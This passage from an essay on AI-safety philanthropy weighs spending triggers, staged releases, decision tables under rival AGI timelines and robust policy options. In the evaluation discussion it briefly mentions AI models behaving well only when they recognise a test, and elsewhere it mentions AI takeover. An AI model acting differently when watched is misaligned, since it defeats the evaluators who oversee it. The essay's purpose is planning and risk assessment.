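Whether METR's November findings meet this threshold depends on its exact wording. They would if the foundation used METR's overall judgement of "around twice", but not if it used the measured 1.9 or the lower end of the interval. If the central estimate equals the threshold, there is roughly an even chance that the true value is higher. That is close to the 53 percent in the opening example, so a foundation with those costs could reasonably use the central estimate. A foundation that feared being late much more than being early should choose a lower threshold.

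The 14-day limit exists because large foundations decide slowly. The trigger should also include a substitute measure in case a company stops sharing its data.

The triggers that AI companies write into their policies can fail. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. By May 2025 it was applying the third level to a new model without having published those tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Its current policy names who can block a major advance, including the chief executive and the board, but the company can change the terms at any time, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling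 Policy v3*.

Never changing a trigger would also be a mistake. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) defends companies' "if-then" commitments as early drafts to be revised as the companies learn, because waiting for fully developed methods could take decades. A foundation could allow revisions but impose a six-month wait on any that would delay spending. Staff could then correct a bad measure but could not abandon the trigger just as it was about to apply.

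### Releasing the money in stages

A foundation can also split its spending in case it misreads the signal. In the opening example, suppose that results grow with the square root of spending in each period, so half the money achieves about 71 percent as much as all of it. The foundation could spend half when the signal appears, then spend the rest nine months later if the signal is confirmed, or save it for the real crunch if the signal proves false. The table shows the units of harm removed, treating early and late spending as separate periods.

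| Plan | Signal is real | Signal is false | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything at once | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Wait for confirmation | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Spend half at once | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

Spending half immediately does much better on average because the first half of the money achieves more than the second. If results grew in direct proportion to spending, as some people hope AI labour will allow, the same plan would average 6.25 units, midway between the other two plans. The foundation would still avoid the worst outcome in each column.

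Releasing money in stages also lets a foundation use different signals for different purposes. It might release 10 percent when an outside evaluator estimates a speedup of 1.5 at any leading company, a condition METR's November report would already have met. That money could pay for better tests and trial purchases of AI labour. Another 30 percent could follow if the estimate reached 3 at one company or 2 at two companies. The foundation could hold a further 40 percent until blind trials showed that AI was doing good safety work, and keep the last 20 percent for a later crunch.

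The early releases would show whether contracts, suppliers and staff could handle larger sums. But each stage takes time, and if crunch time lasted only weeks, most of the reserve would not yet have been released when it ended. A foundation that takes that possibility seriously should put more of the money into the first release, or spend it before any signal appears.

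## Choosing a plan when the risk profiles disagree

A foundation has to choose a spending plan before it knows which risk profile is right. It can compare plans by scoring each one under each profile. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. "Spread risk" combines the recurring profile with the slow erosion of human influence. The split plan spends part of the money now and holds the rest until a trigger occurs.

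| Plan | Early window | Later window | Spread risk | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend early | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Hold a reserve | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Split plan with triggers | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.3 | 2 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score any plan gets under the same risk profile. If the danger comes in the later window, a foundation that spent early scores 4 when it could have scored 9, so its regret is 5. The split plan's regret is never more than 2, and it has the highest average score if the profiles are equally likely, though it isn't the best plan under any single profile.

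A foundation more confident in the early window would spend early instead. If it gives the early window a weight of 0.6, the later window 0.1 and spread risk 0.3, spending early averages 7.0, the split plan 6.4 and the reserve 4.5. With these scores, the choice depends mostly on how likely the later window is, so the foundation doesn't have to settle every dispute about dates. Spending early is best if the later window has less than a 25 percent chance of being right. Holding a reserve is best if that chance is above 50 to 60 percent, depending on the balance between the other two profiles. In between, the split plan is best.

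Hedging lowers the confident foundation's average score by 0.6 points but cuts its largest regret from 5 to 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the foundation trusts its weights. If they should have been 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, spending early would average 0.6 points less than hedging.

Regret is a poor rule by itself because it ignores probability and depends on which plans are being compared. Suppose we add a fourth plan that scores 1, 3 and 12. The largest regret becomes 6 for spending early and 7 for the split plan, which reverses their order even though neither plan has changed. It is safer to choose by weighted average and use regret to check how bad a mistake could be.

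The split plan also needs a trigger that works. If a late signal lowered its score by one point in either window, its equal-weight average would drop to 6.0, no better than spending early.

### Why Ord recommends broad timelines

In his self-published essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should spread their expectations about AI over a wide range of years. Well-informed forecasters disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that they see the evidence more clearly than many of those forecasters. Individual forecasters' ranges are wide too. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

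Ord's own median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress, is 2038. His 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. When Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in August 2026, his median hadn't changed, and he still couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

Some of the disagreement among forecasters comes from their different milestones, and some from what they emphasise. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that it will more probably take 10 or 20, but these claims are compatible, and Ord believes both.

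People with very different medians can also arrive at the same plan. Suppose someone gives spread risk a weight of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 between the early and later windows, with the boundary at about the start of 2031. Kokotajlo's forecast puts roughly half of that 0.7 in the early window, and Ord's puts about a fifth there. The split plan does best in both cases, averaging 6.4. The runner-up is spending early (6.0) on Kokotajlo's dates and the reserve (6.3) on Ord's.

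Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because the experts also think it might not erupt. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, but he expects that by then there will be time only for crude, hurried measures.

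For one person, broad timelines make long projects look better than many people in AI safety assume. If a five-year project keeps 80 percent of its value, it needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the best immediate alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He points to Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and which now has more than 10,000 members. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ord is more likely to remember projects that worked, and a similar organisation founded today may not have the 17 years that Giving What We Can has had to grow.

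Ord recommends that a community put somewhat more work into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for these scenarios, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much. He would like more people in the second group to found research fields, train students and develop policies that today's politics rules out. He says he doesn't know how the community's effort is divided.

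### Betting on the years when effort matters most

Many people accept that AGI could come late but still plan as though it will come soon, because they think their work would achieve more in that case. *Timelines to what?* turns this into a calculation. In its example, someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which would make them 40 percent more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036. The essay takes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of how the most important decisions about AI will be spread over time. It multiplies his estimates for the years before 2029 by three, because a person's work may achieve more then, and those for the years after 2036 by a third.

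| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Without the multipliers, the degree is slightly better, because the student misses 15 points' worth of decisions but gains 40 percent of the next 45 points, which is 18. With the multipliers, the student misses 44 points and gains about 17, so starting work at once is much better.

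The essay says its multipliers may be "totally wrong", but the multiplier for the years before 2029 only has to exceed 1.2, rather than reach three, to reverse the choice. The estimate that 15 percent of the important decisions come before 2029 matters more. If the share is only 10 percent, and the other 5 percentage points move to the years after 2036, the multiplier has to exceed 1.8.

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model includes two reasons for a high multiplier. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will be helping, and it is easier to see what work will be useful. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that someone who prepared for early AGI can change plans if it doesn't arrive, but someone who prepared for late AGI may not have time to do so if it comes early.

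Beliefs about how dangerous AGI is can favor planning for either early or late arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the remaining danger to lie in unusually fast scenarios and so focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AGI comes soon may focus on later scenarios because only those offer a realistic chance of success. Delaney finds the reasons for planning around early dates slightly stronger and tentatively suggests using the 30th percentile of one's own forecast. In Kokotajlo's forecast, that falls shortly after January 2029.

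The same shortage of time can make a person's work less valuable. *AGI Timelines in Governance* gives a 70 percent probability that national policy will have no strong positive effect if AGI arrives by 2030, because advocates usually have to win over the public before politicians will act. Each person working on a law matters more when there are five of them instead of 500, but only if five people are enough to finish it.

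Forethought's research note on short timelines gives different advice for work that lowers the chance of AI takeover and work that improves what happens if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing a small group from seizing power. The second kind is wasted if AI takes over anyway, and the note argues that takeover is probably less likely if AGI comes late, after more years of safety research and public investment. It therefore tentatively suggests aiming this work at scenarios where AGI arrives around 2045. For work against takeover, it suggests that experienced researchers focus on scenarios where AGI arrives early, and funders on those where it arrives nearer 2035.

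The note's estimates are too fragile to count for much in choosing a plan. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over. Taylor's figures were 0.21 for AGI in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both put 2035 first, but Taylor's figures are three to five times as high, mainly because she is much more hopeful about the values of the people who will hold power. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

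Combining this kind of weighting with a decision table risks double counting. The scores in the opening table already include how much a plan achieves under each profile, so also multiplying the early window's weight by three would exaggerate the case for spending early.

### A spending rate that suits many possible worlds

The Center on Long-Term Risk model tests bets of this kind for a whole fund. Cook and Corlouer found that saving for late AGI was rarely wise for someone who expected it soon, but that spending early in case AGI came soon was sometimes wise for someone who expected it late. Even with a median date of 2050, heavy early spending could be best if research was a poor substitute for influence over AI developers, and if that influence faded quickly or soon became expensive. In that case the manager should buy influence while it is cheap. They wanted more work on this early bet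 because it can only be made now.

Their main results each assume one set of inputs. In November 2022 Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for nearly all the inputs and compares how different spending schedules perform across the resulting scenarios. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8 percent a year before then and about 6 percent afterwards.

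For a $4 billion fund, 8 percent is $320 million in the first year, compared with $120 million at the 3 percent that funders were then spending. But 8 percent is still well below the 12 percent that the main model recommended for a medium problem and a 2040 median. Part of the difference probably comes from last-minute spending after a warning, which the simulation allowed and the main results did not. Cook thought the best rates would be higher without such spending.

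He ran few samples and called the results preliminary. They also reflect his beliefs in 2022, when the median forecast for AGI was 2040. A funder could reasonably follow their general direction by spending steadily, at a faster rate than in 2022, and keeping a substantial fund in reserve, but the exact percentages deserve much less trust. The schedule that does best on average across the simulated worlds can do badly in some of them, so it doesn't necessarily keep regret low.

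### Options that help under several profiles

A robust option does acceptably well under several rival risk profiles. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock base a strategy for governments on this idea. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the staff, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. They expect the cost to fall on taxpayers, with only a negligible burden on AI companies. Like other arguments for starting early, theirs depends on the assumption that this capacity takes years to build.

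People with very different expectations about AI support similar measures. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who think AI may transform the world within a decade, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both groups want independent audits, more transparency, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. Their agreement suggests that these measures could win wide support. It is weaker evidence that they would be enough in a crunch, because Kokotajlo's group expects most ways of controlling AI, apart from alignment, to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

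*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two broader requirements: that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers remain stable enough to make this possible. These goals fit every profile, but a funder still needs specific work to fund.

The ratings below are rough judgements about six options that a funder or government could support today.

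| Option | Early window | Later window | Recurring risk | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Good, with access already agreed | Good | Very good | Weak |
| Transparency and whistleblower rules | Good, if already in force | Good | Good | Partial |
| Security for AI models | Good | Partial | Good, with upkeep | Weak |
| Trained people in government | Partial | Good | Very good | Good |
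| Biodefence stocks | Good, if already built | Good, with upkeep | Good, with upkeep | None |
| Tools for collective judgement | Weak | Good | Good | Good, but risky |

Independent evaluation, in which outside experts test AI systems, is useful whenever the danger comes from a particular system, and evaluators learn from each generation of systems. In an early window, they can help only if they already have access to unreleased models. Their work fails if nobody has to act on the results, or if models behave well only when they recognise a test. It also does little against slow erosion, because every model could pass while people hand over more decisions to AI. To detect that, evaluators would have to study institutions too, for example by measuring how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them.

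**Transparency and whistleblower rules** require few resources and give outsiders information they can use under any profile. But they depend on people who know what is happening. As AI takes over more of the research inside a company, fewer employees will be able to notice a problem, so whistleblowers may be scarcest during crunch time. Someone in government also has to read the reports. Under slow erosion, every company could report honestly and the reports could still leave out the companies' combined effect.

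**Security for AI models.** Winter and Bullock want voluntary standards to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a thief copies the weights of a dangerous system, rules that bind its developer no longer control it. Security is worth less later if China has caught up by then, because China would have less to gain from stealing American models. Security also doesn't protect the public from the company that owns the model, and it can make outside scrutiny harder. Both groups in Asterisk's statement think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so a secure laboratory still needs a way to let evaluators in.

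Government officials who understand AI can respond to dangers that nobody has predicted, so they are one of the most widely useful investments. Bullock (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and he wants easier hiring rules because governments can't match private salaries. In an early window there is no time to train graduates, so a government would have to borrow or hire experienced people. The larger danger is political. A reader of Bullock's essay argued that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, which lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, makes it harder to build an expert staff. Bullock also can't promise that agencies will never misuse new powers.

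Stockpiled protective equipment works against an engineered disease in 2028 or 2045, whether or not the attacker used AI, but it covers only this one kind of danger. Forethought's note suggests that a longer wait has mixed effects on biological risk, because governments have more years to prepare but more people also have years of access to AI that could help them make a weapon. Stocks fail if the danger comes before manufacturers can deliver, or if it comes later and nobody has replaced ageing equipment.

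**Tools for collective judgement.** AI could help officials weigh evidence or find agreements that rivals would accept. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, considers work on the political system more robust than many other proposals. He wants policymakers to remain accountable to voters, and governments to be capable of identifying good policies and carrying them out. Tools for collective judgement help most against slow erosion, since people have to notice that they are losing influence before they can defend it. But institutions adopt new tools slowly, which limits their use in an early window, and AI also makes misinformation easier to produce. People may also come to rely on the tools and pass their influence to whoever controls them, which would speed up the erosion.

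### A policy that only looks robust

American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China look useful under every profile, because a rival with less computing power puts less pressure on American companies to rush. But Ord writes that if AGI arrives in 2035, the controls may well have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. White House officials considered this risk when they drafted the controls, he says, but they were thinking about earlier dates.

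Suppose the controls do 3 points of good in an early window and 4 points of harm in a later one. They then help on average only if the early window is more than 57 percent likely. The harm is uncertain, since China might have built the same industry without the controls, but a funder who looked only at the early window would not have considered it. Checking whether an option does harm under some profile is at least as important as asking how much it helps under the most likely one.

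Shares in today's leading AI companies, held as a reserve, have a similar weakness. According to Forethought's note, they are most valuable if AGI comes soon, because during a long wait the market could crash or other companies could overtake the current leaders.

### Whether hedging spreads effort too thinly

The AI safety field can hedge while each organisation concentrates on one thing. Concentrating matters when projects need a minimum size, because a group that splits its resources among them may do none of them well. Suppose three projects, one of them to test AI models properly, each need $5 million a year. A donor with $6 million who divides it equally gives each project $2 million, and if nobody else contributes, all three fail. But AI safety nonprofits together spend about $1 billion a year, which is enough to run all three at full size.

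Delaney recommends the same division of labour for people. Someone who works at a leading AI company or in a key government post should concentrate on preparing for AGI to arrive very early, and a high-school student on preparing for it to arrive later, even if they agree about when it is likely to come. A researcher who split each week between preparing for AGI in 2028 and preparing for it in 2045 would probably do both jobs badly.

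Specialisation can go wrong if everyone specialises in the same thing. Suppose 100 donors all hold the confident foundation's weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and each chooses the plan with the highest average. All of them spend early, and the field has nothing left for the later window, although every donor gave it a 10 percent chance. To avoid this, donors need to know what the others are doing. Delaney suggests finding out how much effort now goes towards each set of dates. For the moment people are guessing. Ord suspects that the field leans too far towards early dates, but *Timelines to what?* says it is unclear whether the balance is far off.

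With that information, a small donor could fill the largest gap. Suppose the field puts 70 percent of its money into the early window, 20 percent into the later one and 10 percent into spread risk, while the donor thinks the right shares are 50, 30 and 20. Following the proportional rule, the donor divides the right shares by the actual ones and gets about 0.7, 1.5 and 2. Spread risk has the highest ratio, so the donor should give everything to work on it, even though they think the early window matters most.

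A large foundation would overshoot if it put its whole budget into one risk profile. If it holds half of a $100 million total, and the other donors have put $35 million into the early window, $10 million into the later one and $5 million into spread risk, it should add $15 million to the early window, $20 million to the later one and $15 million to spread risk. That brings the totals to $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, and each of the foundation's shares can still pay for projects large enough to work.
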